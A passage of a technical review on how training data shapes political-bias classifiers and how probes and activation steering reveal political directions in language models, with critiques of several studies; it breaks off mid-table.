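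Deleting 400 left texts makes the classes equal in size, but whether a text names the Greens still predicts every label. Deleting more texts could not produce the last row, because the original data has no right texts that name the Greens and no left texts that don't. The developer would have to find or write such texts, for example right-leaning criticism of the Greens.

The balancing test on German party tweets equalized only the classes, and so did the more recent *Directional Hallucinations* (2026). In it, Wang, Cunningham and colleagues studied the political leaning of unsupported statements that language models make when answering questions about news articles. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, on articles with expert labels from AllSides. They discarded surplus left articles until each side had 7,226, though the paper elsewhere counts only 7,214 right articles. They kept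 the classes equal when they set aside articles for testing, but describe no balancing of outlets or topics.

The classifier was 74% accurate. It labeled 53.4% of the test articles "left", compared with 67.5% of the language models' unsupported statements. Wang and colleagues argue that a classifier trained on balanced data, with only a slight tendency toward "left", can't account for such a large skew.

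Because the classes were equal in size, the classifier is unlikely to favor "left" from having seen more left articles in training, but the balance doesn't show which cues it learned. It was trained on the first 256 tokens of each article, including the headline, and then labeled single sentences written by language models. If it had relied on the style of particular outlets, those sentences would lack its usual cues, and it might label most of them "left" for reasons unrelated to politics. It would be better to compare the unsupported statements with supported sentences from the same answers. If the classifier also labeled two thirds of the supported sentences "left", the skew would not be specific to the unsupported ones.

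### Keeping whole outlets out of the training data

Baly and colleagues' AllSides collection has fairly equal classes and covers its main topics from all three political sides. BERT's accuracy still fell by 43 points when the training data contained no articles from the test outlets. For this harder test, the researchers used 46 outlets for training, 15 for choosing settings and 12 for testing. For the easier one, they added the remaining 5,470 articles from the 12 test outlets to the data used for training and choosing settings. This made the training set about 17% larger, which is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A recurrent network showed a similar drop, from 66.2% to 32.3%.

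They then tried to make the classifiers less dependent on outlets. Their more successful method trains on groups of three articles about the same topic. The first article, a, is the reference. The second, p, has the same political label but comes from a different outlet, and the third, n, has a different label but comes from the same outlet as a. Training minimizes

max(D(a, p) − D(a, n) + ε, 0)

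where D is the distance between two articles' vectors and ε is a required margin. A model that mainly represents the outlet would place a close to n and far from p. With invented distances of 4 to p and 2 to n, and a margin of 1, the penalty is 4 − 2 + 1 = 3. It falls to zero only when p is closer to a than n is, by at least the margin.

These groups depend on rare articles whose labels differ from their outlet's own. If two articles from one outlet have different labels, at least one must be such an article, and the whole collection has only 1,080 of them. The researchers made 35,017 groups, so they must have used each of these articles more than 30 times on average. These articles correspond to the empty cells in the invented table, and a dataset labeled purely by outlet would have none.

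The triplet method raised BERT's accuracy on unseen outlets to 51.4%, about ten points better than always giving the most common label. An alternative that penalized the model for making the outlet recognizable reached 46.2%. The researchers trained each model only once, and 51.4% is still far below BERT's 79.8% on familiar outlets.

Another experiment suggests that the method improved what BERT extracted from the articles. A classifier given only the Twitter profiles of an outlet's followers was 62.7% accurate. Adding BERT's ordinary article vectors raised this only to 63.1%, but adding the vectors trained on groups of three raised it to 72.0%. The ordinary vectors apparently added almost no information about ideology beyond what the follower profiles already provided.

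Chatterjee and Bauer (2026), in *Beyond Ideological Similarity*, used the same collection but balanced the political labels and the topics, again with no outlets shared between training and testing. Their main versions of RoBERTa had average F1 scores between 34 and 39, while random guessing among three equal classes would score about 33. They call these results exploratory because they used the test labels to choose some of the training settings. That would normally raise the scores, so it can't explain why they are low. Balancing labels and topics was evidently not enough for these models to recognize ideology in unfamiliar outlets.

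Most of these versions were also trained on groups of three articles, but this helped less than in the earlier study. The reason may be that Chatterjee and Bauer didn't require the article with the opposite label to come from the same outlet, so a model could often separate the two by recognizing their outlets. This explanation is uncertain because the models and training data also differed between the studies.

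### Inoffensive tweets from one political side

*Impact of Politically Biased Data on Hate Speech Classification* (Wich, Bauer and Groh, 2020) studies the effect of politically narrow training data. The original dataset had 5,147 German tweets labeled offensive and 10,420 labeled inoffensive. The researchers kept the offensive tweets and replaced 33%, 66% or 100% of the inoffensive ones with tweets from a left-wing network of Twitter users, a right-wing network or a politically neutral sample. The replacements had the same distribution of topics as the original inoffensive tweets.

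Replacing all the inoffensive tweets gave an F1 of 84.8 with neutral data, 83.1 with left-wing data and 78.7 with right-wing data. The right-wing result already differed significantly from the others when 33% of those tweets were replaced, whereas the left-wing and neutral results hardly differed until all of them were. Wich and colleagues conclude that political bias in training data makes hate-speech classifiers worse.

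That conclusion is stronger than the experiment allows, because the replaced tweets were in the test data too. The right-wing classifier had to tell right-wing tweets from offensive ones, which may be harder than the neutral classifier's task of telling neutral tweets from the same offensive ones. The researchers acknowledge that right-wing hate speech may be overrepresented among the offensive tweets, which would make the right-wing task harder. They also assumed that the replacement tweets were inoffensive because they were still available on Twitter, but nobody had checked. Testing all three classifiers on the same human-labeled tweets would separate the effect of the training data from the difficulty of the test.

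F1 also rose as they replaced more tweets, regardless of political side. They attribute this to the new tweets being less similar to the offensive ones. At 100% replacement, every offensive tweet came from the old collection and every inoffensive tweet from the new one, so anything that distinguished the two collections predicted the label perfectly. A topic or a name from the news of early 2020 could have served as a cue.

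The researchers then used SHAP to compare one fully replaced classifier of each kind on two tweets. They chose these tweets because a politically biased classifier had mislabeled them. The first, labeled offensive, mocks "Gutmenschen", a contemptuous word for do-gooders that is common on the German right. The second, labeled inoffensive, claims that Angela Merkel would have been out of office long ago if the people ("Volk") could elect the chancellor directly.

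| | Left-wing data | Neutral data | Right-wing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP score of "Gutmenschen" | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Probability that the first tweet is offensive | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| SHAP score of "Volk" | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| SHAP score of "Merkel" | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Probability that the second tweet is offensive | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

The same words in the same tweet had very different effects depending on the training data. The researchers explain the scores for "Gutmenschen" by how often the word and its variants occur in the inoffensive tweets: 54 times in the right-wing data, 39 in the neutral data and 38 in the left-wing data. This may be part of the reason, but the left-wing and neutral scores differ by 0.09 although their counts are almost identical, so something else must matter too. Retraining the classifiers with different random seeds would show how much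 these scores vary by chance.

The word for "chancellor" in the second tweet is a clearer case. It never occurred in the left-wing inoffensive tweets, and it counted toward an offensive prediction only in the left-wing classifier, with a SHAP score of 0.08. Matching the topics didn't prevent this, because two sets of tweets can cover the same topics in different words.

### Rebalancing a concept

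A classifier can also associate a whole subject with a label, including words for that subject that it never saw in training. Zhou, Xu and colleagues tested this mainly on customer and film reviews in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (2023). They used ChatGPT to mark which reviews mentioned concepts such as food, service or music, except in one dataset that people had already marked. For each concept, they made a biased training set by taking the reviews that mentioned it and keeping only those with the more common label. If that label was positive for food, a model trained this way might label a negative review of a Thai steak as positive, even if it had never seen the words "Thai steak".

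They measured the bias for two labels as

Bias = Δ₁ − Δ₀

where Δ₁ is how much more accurate the model is on positive reviews that mention the concept than on positive reviews that don't, and Δ₀ is the same difference for negative reviews. Suppose mentioning food raises accuracy on positive reviews from 90% to 95% and lowers it on negative reviews from 90% to 80%. The bias is 5 − (−10) = 15, and the positive sign means that food pushes the model toward "positive". A similar formula covers star ratings.

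The table gives some of the results for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

| Concept and reviews | Label kept in the biased data | Bias after original training | Bias after biased training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, restaurants | Positive | −0.71 | 14.94 |
| Service, restaurants | Positive | −0.34 | 13.06 |
| Color, shoes | Positive | 1.38 | 14.99 |
| Service, Yelp | Negative | 2.44 | −3.85 |
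| Music, films | Positive | 12.07 | 8.25 |

The bias usually moved toward the label the researchers had kept. Music was an exception, but its bias was already large with the original data, in which most reviews mentioning music were positive.

Zhou and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias in models trained on the original data. Its average size was 4.90 across the eight review concepts they targeted. Hiding the ten words most associated with each concept lowered the average only to about 4.4 (calculated from the published scores) and increased the bias for two concepts. Deleting reviews until each concept occurred equally with both labels lowered the average to 3.43. Adding reviews to reach the same balance worked best, lowering it to 2.74 without reducing average accuracy. ChatGPT wrote the extra reviews by inserting the concept into existing ones. For example, it added a sentence about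 a small café to a negative review of a zoo.

Hiding words probably did so little because a concept can appear in too many forms. The same problem could arise in political texts. If most training texts about immigration lean right, removing the word "immigration" would still leave many related words, such as "border" and "asylum". This fits how the Austrian classifier assigned Social Democrats to right-wing parties when they mentioned immigration.

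Balancing the number of positive and negative reviews that mention a concept didn't remove the bias. For "style" in shoe reviews, it fell only from 11.56 to 9.16. Some of the remaining bias may come from pretraining, or arise because positive reviews about style are easier to classify than negative ones. The added reviews could also introduce a new cue. ChatGPT wrote them to fill in the less common label, so its writing style would predict that label among reviews that mention the concept.

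### How far balancing can go

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that too little balancing leaves some spurious cues in the data, while too much leaves nothing to learn. Theirs is an opinion paper with small constructed examples, but the logic is easy to check. The strictest proposal they discuss requires every word to occur equally often with every label. Here is an invented political dataset that meets this requirement:

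| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| cut taxes | Right |
| raise taxes | Left |
| cut defense spending | Left |
| raise defense spending | Right |

"Cut", "raise", "taxes" and "defense spending" each occur once under each label, so none of them predicts the label alone. A classifier could label every text correctly by learning the positions, but it could also do so by memorizing the four phrases these terms form. A classifier that memorized the phrases would label "never cut taxes" as right-wing because it contains "cut taxes".

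The developer could add that text with the label "left", along with "never" versions of the other three. Each phrase would then occur under both labels, but a classifier could memorize the longer phrases. If the developer balanced every combination of words, up to the length of the longest text, no difference between the labels would remain. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove all the spurious cues and keep enough of the useful ones.

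They also doubt that removing every simple association is desirable. People rely on default assumptions, for example that someone who receives a gift is happy, and drop them when the context requires it. A political classifier may need such defaults too. Authors on the right argue for lower taxes more often, and a developer would want a classifier of economic ideology to learn this association. If the developer balanced arguments for lower taxes across the labels, the classifier would lose the concept along with the cue. The developer has to decide which associations are spurious, because the counts alone don't show it.

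Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can remove some spurious cues and help models generalize. Rather than balancing data ever more strictly, they suggest training on data with more negation, sarcasm and other context, and building models that decline to answer when they have too little context.

A more targeted approach is to train on edited pairs. Someone changes a text just enough to change its correct label, and the classifier trains on both versions. For example, they might rewrite an article that argues for lower taxes so that it argues for higher taxes, keeping the same outlet phrases, names and topic. Everything the two versions share then occurs once under each label. This fills the empty cells of the count table, and the developer doesn't have to list the cues in advance.

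*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) reports results on judging whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. Editors revised one of the two sentences to change the correct label.

| Training data | Accuracy on original examples | Accuracy on edited examples |
|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original examples | 77.8% | 55.4% |
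| 8,300 examples, original and edited | 73.5% | 67.1% |
| 500,000 original examples | 90.4% | 64.3% |

For the same amount of training data, including edited examples raised accuracy on edited examples by almost 12 points and lowered accuracy on the originals by about 4. Training on this mix also gave slightly higher accuracy on edited examples than training on 60 times as much original data. Part of this gain could come from the classifier learning how the editors typically made their changes, because the training and test edits came from the same process.

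A recurrent network that saw only the hypothesis was 69% accurate after training on original examples, although the correct label depends on both the premise and the hypothesis. After training on original and edited examples together, it was only 44% accurate, because the edits had made the hypothesis much less useful as a shortcut.

Small edits can also be so uniform that they create a new cue, as would happen if an editor always turned "supports" into "opposes". *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) argues that minimal edits produce simplistic changes, and uses a language model to make looser, more varied ones. Adding these to the training data improved sentiment classification on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text, and in some settings worked better than edits written by people. The disadvantage of looser edits is that the original and edited texts share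 fewer cues.

### Training on one kind of text and testing on another

A classifier can't learn the style of particular newspapers if its training data contains no news articles. In *Ideology Prediction of German Political Texts*, Schneider, Steuber and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 13 transformers on speeches from the German parliament and statements from the Wahl-O-Mat, an official online guide that compares voters' opinions with the parties' positions. They labeled each speech by the parties' reactions, such as applause, instead of by the speaker's party. To vary the language, they also had a language model rewrite the texts in five styles, including a child's words and a social media post.

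The classifiers estimate how much each of six parties would agree with a text and combine the estimates into a score from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Schneider and colleagues tested them on politicians' tweets and on about 10 million articles from 33 newspapers. On average, the best classifier's mean score for a newspaper differed by 0.185 from the newspaper's rating in a survey of 1,148 people. Their main reported figure is 0.172, but they obtained it by adjusting the parties' positions on the scale to fit the same 33 newspapers.

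Performance on familiar sources was a poor guide to performance on newspapers. One version of EuroBERT had one of the three best F1 scores on held-out speeches and statements, 0.79, but its average error on newspapers was 0.419. GBERT, a German version of BERT, had an F1 of only 0.73 but an average error of 0.196 on newspapers.

The newspaper test is better than testing on the training sources, but it shows little about how well the classifier judges single articles, because averaging thousands of articles can cancel out many mistakes. A newspaper could also get a right-leaning score because it often writes about immigration, even if the classifier can't tell which side an article takes. The tweets test the classifier on single texts, though only against the author's party. Accuracy was over 80% for tweets with at least 50 words and between 50% and 65% for shorter ones.

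Chatterjee and Bauer kept the source of the texts the same and changed what RoBERTa had to predict from them. Before fine-tuning, they trained it on 339,215 news articles to predict hidden words and to group articles by political side. Some versions also had to predict each article's themes, its overall tone or both. They then fine-tuned the models on three other datasets, which covered the ideology of tweets, biased sentences in news (from *In Plain Sight*) and whether tweets were for or against a named target.

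None of the extra tasks clearly improved any of the six main scores. The only difference whose margin of error excluded zero was a loss of 3.5 points. Certain kinds of error changed much more than the main scores did:

| Error | Without themes and tone | With both |
|---|---|---|
| Missing loaded wording in *The New York Times* | 52.7% | 36.9% |
| Missing loaded wording at Fox News | 51.6% | 45.4% |
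| Wrongly flagging sentences in *The New York Times* | 11.6% | 15.9% |
| Classifying "for" as "against" | 29.3% | 24.1% |
| Classifying "against" as "for" | 12.8% | 15.2% |

These changes could alter the conclusions of a study that compares outlets. Without the extra tasks, the model missed loaded wording about equally often in both outlets, but with them it missed noticeably more in Fox News articles. *The New York Times* would therefore look more biased by comparison, even though the articles were the same. The exact figures are uncertain because the rates for single outlets varied widely among the ten test portions, but they illustrate how a classifier's behavior can change while its overall score stays stable.

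### Narrow training with broad effects

Training on one subject can also affect how a model handles others. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions, one with right-leaning answers, one with left-leaning answers and one with balanced answers. The answers were factually defensible and didn't mention parties or politicians.

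The researchers then asked the trained models about unrelated subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, and another copy of GPT-4.1 rated the political leaning of the answers from 0 to 1. Training on right-leaning answers about economics moved the average rating 0.186 to the right, and training on left-leaning ones moved it 0.168 to the left. Models from other companies gave very similar ratings. Training on 100 questions about music had a comparable effect when the answers favored country music (coded as right) or pop, indie and hip-hop (coded as left).

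The balanced economics answers moved the model to the right too. Graham and colleagues suggest that even balanced economics has right-leaning implications compared with GPT-4.1's usual answers. Or GPT-4.1 may have started left of center, in which case balanced answers would move it to the right. Either way, a dataset that gives both sides equal space can still change a model that wasn't already neutral.

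Mixing in an equal amount of general training data reduced the effects but did not eliminate them. The left-trained model kept about half of its shift and still differed significantly in all ten political categories, while the right-trained model differed significantly in only two. The effect was much smaller in Gemma-3, an open model from Google, at 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left.

These results suggest that narrow data can teach a model more than narrow cues. GPT-4.1 responded consistently across many subjects, as expected from a learned concept, but the concept seems to have been broader than the economic position in the training data. Part of the effect may be superficial. When asked to choose a physical direction, such as left or right at a fork, the right-trained model chose right-coded directions 54% of the time and the left-trained model 42%, compared with 47% for the original.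 Graham and colleagues think this may be a shallow association between words.

GPT-4.1 wrote answers in the study rather than labeling texts. A classifier trained only on articles about taxes might similarly apply broad political associations to immigration, but the study doesn't test this.

### Attention under changed training data

None of the studies in this table measured attention.

| Study | What varied in training | What the researchers measured |
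|---|---|---|
| Baly and colleagues | Whether the test outlets were included; groups of three articles | Outputs |
| Wich and colleagues | Political side of the inoffensive tweets | Outputs, and SHAP scores for two tweets |
| Zhou and colleagues | How often a concept occurred with each label | Outputs, and how word vectors clustered in one model |
| Chatterjee and Bauer | Extra tasks on themes and tone | Outputs |
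| Schneider and colleagues | The model, with the same training texts | Outputs |
| Graham and colleagues | Political side of answers on one subject | Outputs |

The results for edited pairs are also accuracies, so the pair of German tweets is the most direct evidence of how training data changes the influence of individual words. That evidence comes from attribution scores in a recurrent network with no attention layer. The researchers who balanced the German party tweets displayed attention weights, but they didn't compare them before and after balancing.

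In the invented dataset described earlier, "Herald" occurred once in every right text. If a developer also added the name once to every left text, it would be equally common under both labels. Wu and colleagues' theorem about simple attention classifiers suggests that the first training step would then no longer push the name toward either label, so its attention weight should not grow much. A BERT classifier might behave differently, since it starts with attention patterns from pretraining and mixes information between words.

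To test this directly, a researcher would train several BERT classifiers on the original texts and several on the same texts with "Herald" added to the left-leaning ones, then run them all on the same new articles. Several copies are necessary because Wiegreffe and Pinter found that attention can differ between classifiers trained on identical data. The researcher would record the attention on "Herald" and how often deleting the name changed the label. If deleting it no longer changed the label but its attention weight stayed high, a heatmap would still highlight a cue that the classifier no longer used. If both fell, attention would have tracked the change in this case. Even if attention shifted to "tax", however, the researcher still wouldn't know whether the classifier had learned an economic position or a party's slogan.

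## Looking for political concepts in a model's internal activations

To find out whether a classifier has learned an economic position or only a slogan, a researcher can search its internal vectors, called activations, for a pattern that tracks the position. The usual method is to train a probe, a small and normally linear model that predicts the concept from the activations. The researcher then checks whether the probe still works on material unlike its training data, and whether shifting the activations along the direction the probe found changes the model's output accordingly.

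Most of this research on politics uses generative models rather than classifiers. Both are transformers, so the same tests are possible on a classifier such as a fine-tuned BERT. The experiment that froze news classifiers and trained a new last layer to name the outlet was in effect a probe, though it did not change the activations.

### What an attention head passes on

Researchers often probe attention heads one at a time. They use the vector that the head outputs, which is different from its attention weights.

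A head can carry political information even when its attention weights look uninformative. Suppose a head gives "taxes" a weight of 0.3 and the full stop a weight of 0.7 in both "Cut taxes." and "Raise taxes." For simplicity, each vector here is a single number, and the full stop's is 0. Earlier layers have mixed the verb into the vector at "taxes", which is 5 after "cut" and −5 after "raise". The head outputs 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 for the first sentence and −1.5 for the second. A probe on this output could separate the two political positions perfectly, but the heatmaps of the weights would be identical, with the full stop darkest in both.

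### Predicting lawmakers' ideology

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, probed three open language models. They asked each model for a statement by a named member of the US Congress, began the answer with "In 2019, [name] said that", and recorded the output of every head. Each model has 32 layers of 32 heads, so they trained 1,024 probes per model. Each probe makes the prediction

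ŷ = θ · x

where x is the head's output and θ is a list of coefficients that the probe learns.

The probes predicted DW-NOMINATE, a score from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) that political scientists calculate from how each lawmaker voted on bills. Kim and colleagues trained the probes on half of the 552 lawmakers, tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The table shows rank correlations.

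| | Llama-2-7b-chat | Mistral-7b-instruct | Vicuna-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers' scores, best head | 0.854 | 0.846 | 0.861 |
| Lawmakers' scores, best head with a non-linear probe | 0.855 | 0.838 | 0.872 |
| Randomly shuffled scores | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.156 |
| Lawmakers' scores, average of the 32 best heads | 0.870 | 0.864 | 0.885 |
| News outlets' slant, same 32 heads | 0.798 | 0.764 | 0.720 |

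The shuffled scores serve as a control task, in which a probe is trained on labels that carry no real information. A probe that did well on these labels would be flexible enough to fit almost anything, so its success on the real labels would be weak evidence about the model. Here the probes did poorly on the shuffled scores. The best of 1,024 heads would reach a correlation of roughly 0.14 by chance alone.

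Kim and colleagues gave the models the names of 400 news outlets, kept the probes unchanged, and compared the predictions with ratings from Ad Fontes Media. The correlations were lower than for lawmakers but still high, so the probes evidently found something that lawmakers and outlets share. However, both tests relied on names, so they show that the models associate names with political sides, not that they can recognize the side an anonymous article takes.

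Kim and colleagues applied the probes to essays that the models wrote about political issues, coloring each token by its predicted slant. "Immigration can cause problems" was colored as conservative, and a passage about a woman's right to make decisions about her own body was colored as liberal. They left a systematic evaluation for later work. Readers can over-interpret these colored essays as easily as attention heatmaps, because they already expect such passages to be colored that way.

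### Party or ideology

A probe trained on lawmakers might detect little besides their party. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026) notes that language researchers use "ideology" for a stance on an issue, a left–right leaning or a party affiliation, and in Congress the last two are hard to separate.

A probe that detected only party could still correlate strongly with the scores. If the two parties were equally large and every Republican had a higher score than every Democrat, which is close to the truth for recent Congresses, a probe that gave everyone in a party the same prediction would have a rank correlation of 0.87 with the scores. If its predictions varied at random within each party, the correlation would be 0.75. The best heads reached about 0.85. Most of that could come from party, though the probes may also carry some information about positions within a party.

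Kim and colleagues shuffled the scores across all lawmakers, which removes information about both a lawmaker's party and their position within it. Shuffling the scores only within each party would be a better control task. This would keep the party information, so if the probes predicted the real scores better than the shuffled ones, the difference would measure what they detect beyond party.

The transfer to news outlets is some evidence that the direction represents ideology rather than party, since outlets don't belong to parties. But Fox News is closely associated with Republicans, and a party direction could reflect that association. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) acknowledges the criticism that DW-NOMINATE reduces ideology to party divisions. Zhang replies that the direction still affects other political tasks, perhaps because online discussions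 use party and ideology interchangeably. That would make the direction useful for predicting a model's behavior, but it wouldn't separate ideology from party.

Results from other countries suggest that the direction is tied to a particular kind of politics. When Kim and colleagues applied the Llama-2 probes to 411 parties outside the United States, the correlation with ratings of the parties' manifestos was 0.531. The correlation was between 0.845 and 0.920 in New Zealand, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, but weak or negative in some other countries.

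### Changing the activations

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses it, researchers steer the model by adding the probe's direction to the activations as it writes:

x′ = x + ασθ

Here σ is the typical spread of the head's outputs, and α sets the strength. In the study by Kim and colleagues, a negative α should make the text more liberal and a positive α more conservative. They generated 1,134 essays on nine issues, and GPT-4o rated the slant of each. On a sample of 21 essays, its ratings agreed closely with the average ratings from ten people.

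With at least 64 heads altered, the correlation between α and the essays' slant was 0.607 for Llama-2, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna. This is good evidence that the direction can influence what the models write, although the effect was much less consistent in Mistral and Vicuna.

In Llama-2, one head in layer 26 predicted lawmakers' scores with a correlation of 0.840, nearly as high as the best head. Yet steering the heads in layers 22 to 32 had no detectable effect on slant (a correlation of −0.022), while steering those in earlier layers gave a correlation of 0.540. The late heads carry the information, but changing it there is apparently too late to alter the essay's position. The steering test is necessary because choosing heads by probe accuracy alone would miss this difference. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) describes a similar check for probes of individual parties, which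 reverses the sign of the vectors found to test whether they contribute to party words in the output.

### Steering a model that detects bias

Zhang also tested whether the direction affects how a model labels text, which is closer to what a political classifier does. GPT-4o-mini wrote 240 policy statements in the names of 40 lawmakers, and Zhang steered three other models while they labeled each statement liberal, neutral or conservative. The table shows the correlation between steering strength and the average label. A negative number means steering a model to the left made it label more statements conservative.

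| Model | 8 heads altered | 16 heads altered | 32 heads altered | 64 heads altered | 96 heads altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

The label coding given in the paper would reverse these signs, but its text, chart and table caption agree on the direction described here.

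Zhang compares the result for Llama-2 and Qwen to a change of viewpoint, because more statements look conservative from further left. Llama-3.1 mostly did the opposite, labeling more statements liberal when steered to the left. Zhang suggests that the model treats its own leaning and the leaning it detects as the same thing.

Each of these correlations is based on only seven averages, one for each steering strength, so a value near −1 shows that the labels changed steadily but not how much they changed. In Llama-2, the change was large. With 32 heads altered, the strongest leftward steering made the model label most statements conservative, and the strongest rightward steering made it label most of them liberal. The direction clearly affects bias detection, but steering this strong makes the model bad at it, because it gives nearly every statement the same label.

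Steering might also have made the word "liberal" or "conservative" more likely as an answer, without affecting how the model processed the statement. Having the model answer "A" or "B", and switching which letter stands for which side, would help rule this out.

Steering along the direction had less effect on simulated voting. Zhang used 40 prompts that asked whom a liberal or a conservative would vote for, Joe Biden or Donald Trump. The liberal voter overwhelmingly chose Biden in all three models, regardless of steering. For the conservative voter, rightward steering increased votes for Trump in Llama-3.1, increased votes for Biden in Llama-2, and changed little in Qwen.

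Zhang concludes that voting may depend on a different internal dimension, or that later training may have made the models harder to steer on elections. A simpler explanation for some of this is that a prompt describing the voter as liberal already makes the likely answer clear, so steering has little left to change. That can't explain why Llama-2's conservative voter moved the wrong way, which is a problem for the idea of one general political direction.

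### Side effects of steering

Steering can change much more than the intended concept. When Kim and colleagues used strengths beyond 30 in either direction, fewer than 40% of the texts were coherent. Even at strengths up to 30, leftward steering made essays on gun control and climate change much longer than rightward steering did. When Zhang asked Llama-2 to rewrite statements neutrally, strong leftward steering added phrases such as "systemic oppression", while strong rightward steering made an example text incoherent.

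Tam (2026) found more worrying side effects in *The Amplifying Mirror* when steering Llama 3.1 8B Instruct along a direction learned from tweets by members of Congress. Even at the weakest strength tested, the model invented quotations from real politicians, including one in which a Republican congressman predicted a tax increase of 20% to 30% under Medicare for All.

Removing the direction also had mixed results. A sentence about Bernie Sanders became a neutral biography, but the model still described Medicare for All as "a step back for patient care". Tam suggests that other directions may also carry partisan information, or that later layers may restore what the intervention removed.

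Researchers usually reduce this problem by steering gently and checking that the text stays coherent, but the invented quotation shows that coherence isn't enough. As with edits to a text, they should also measure what else changed. If steering changes both the political position and the style, they can't tell from the experiment which one the direction represents.

### One political axis or four

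Much of this research assumes that political positions lie on a single line from left to right. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that this mixes separate concepts. Their example is France's National Front, which people usually call far right although it supports some left-leaning economic policies.

The researchers built a dataset of about 10,000 statements on four dimensions: equality versus markets in economics, internationalism versus nationalism in diplomacy, liberty versus authority in civil matters, and progress versus tradition in society. They looked for a direction for each dimension in the activations of eight open models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters. Linear probes worked best, with average accuracy between 91.8% and 96.5% depending on the model. These figures use the best layer for each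 dimension, which somewhat inflates them.

In layer 8 of Llama3-8B, the directions for economic equality and civil authority had a correlation of 0.85, although Hu and colleagues count equality as left and authority as right. By layer 28, the correlation was −0.17. They conclude that their method can separate concepts that are mixed in the early layers.

The correlation of 0.85 warrants caution because it comes from the least accurate of the three methods. This method finds the direction along which the activations vary most, without using the left and right labels. In an early layer, that direction could reflect the wording or format of the statements, which would make the directions for two unrelated concepts look alike. The improvement by layer 28 also occurs inside the model as it processes the text, so it alone isn't evidence that using four dimensions separates the concepts better.

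A test on new material provides better evidence. Hu and colleagues trained one probe on the left–right axis without separating the four dimensions. It worked fairly well on statements similar to its training data but was less accurate on questions from two online political tests, while the four separate probes stayed accurate. The four dimensions come from one of those tests, so the new material wasn't completely independent.

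A model may mix the four concepts together even if each has its own probe. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) reports that political framings in a prompt shift models' answers on several axes together, though it doesn't claim to identify the mechanism. For a political classifier, the most useful test cases would be texts that combine positions from different sides, such as an argument for both lower taxes and more immigration. A probe for economic position should give that argument the same score as one for lower taxes alone.

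### Partisan structure after alignment training

Tam's direction came from a probe trained on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. The probe had an AUC of 0.945, which means a randomly chosen Republican tweet scored higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one 94.5% of the time. When Tam asked the model directly for the author's party, it answered correctly for 64.4% of tweets.

AUC and accuracy are different measures, so the gap is smaller than these numbers suggest. If the scores follow bell curves, the probe's accuracy would be roughly 83% to 87%. That is still about 20 points better than the model's own answers, so the activations contain information that the answers don't reflect. Some of this information may identify individual authors. If the same members' tweets appeared in both the training and test data, recognizing their habits could have raised the probe's score, much as recognizing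 outlets raised BERT's.

A second study, *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026), compared versions of Llama 3.1 8B from before and after alignment training, which uses examples and human preferences to make a model follow instructions and behave acceptably. On 84 prompts, the scores along the partisan direction had a range of 1.753 before this training and about 0.40 afterward. The aligned model also wrote balanced text where the earlier one often took a side.

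Tam broke the activations down into 32,768 features, only 64 of which are active at a time, and found five with recognizable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden. Some of these were occasionally active in the earlier model, but in the aligned model, none was active on any of the 84 prompts. Artificially adding two of them made the earlier model's text partisan but left the aligned model's text balanced. With the anti-Biden feature, for example, the earlier model generated text calling federal diversity programs "a joke", while the aligned model generated a description of their purpose.

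Tam concludes that alignment training leaves the partisan structure in place but cuts its connection to the output. The results for the two features support this, but the conclusion is too strong for the direction as a whole, because in *The Amplifying Mirror*, steering the same aligned model along the full direction made its text partisan. Tam also notes that steering changed the internal partisan score equally in both models, but adding the same vector to each guarantees this, so it isn't evidence about how they work. The comparison of score ranges is also a problem because the direction came from the aligned model and, as Tam warns, may not measure partisanship in the earlier one.

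The study also found that the "partisan" score partly measures writing style. One feature, active mainly on tweets with numbered lists, citations and formal wording, contributed more than any other feature on 83 of the 84 prompts and accounted for about a fifth of the aligned model's average score. Republicans wrote 18 of the 20 tweets that Tam lists as examples, but the topics varied widely. A probe, like a classifier, can therefore learn an author's style instead of a political position.

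### Testing fine-tuned classifiers directly

The closest tests on fine-tuned classifiers come from research on abusive language. *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2023) tests whether three RoBERTa classifiers treat any negative emotion as abuse. The classifiers, Civil Comments, Jigsaw and TweetEval, are named after their training data.

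They wrote simple sentences that described groups such as immigrants with words of disgust or anger, and trained a linear model to separate these sentences' classification-token vectors from those of random tweets. This gave them a direction v for the concept. They then calculated

S = ∇h · v

where h is the classifier's score for "abusive" and ∇h is its gradient with respect to the classification token's vector. If S is positive, moving a text's vector slightly toward the concept raises the score. Unlike an ordinary probe, this measures whether the classifier's final step responds to the concept.

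Nejadgholi and colleagues calculated S for 2,000 tweets and repeated the procedure with directions made from random tweets. They separately tested the classifiers on 140 hateful sentences, such as "[group] are disgusting," and 140 sentences that object to hateful language, such as "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting."

| Classifier | Share of tweets with positive S, concept and random | Average strength of the positive effect, concept and random | Average error on the test sentences |
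|---|---|---|---|
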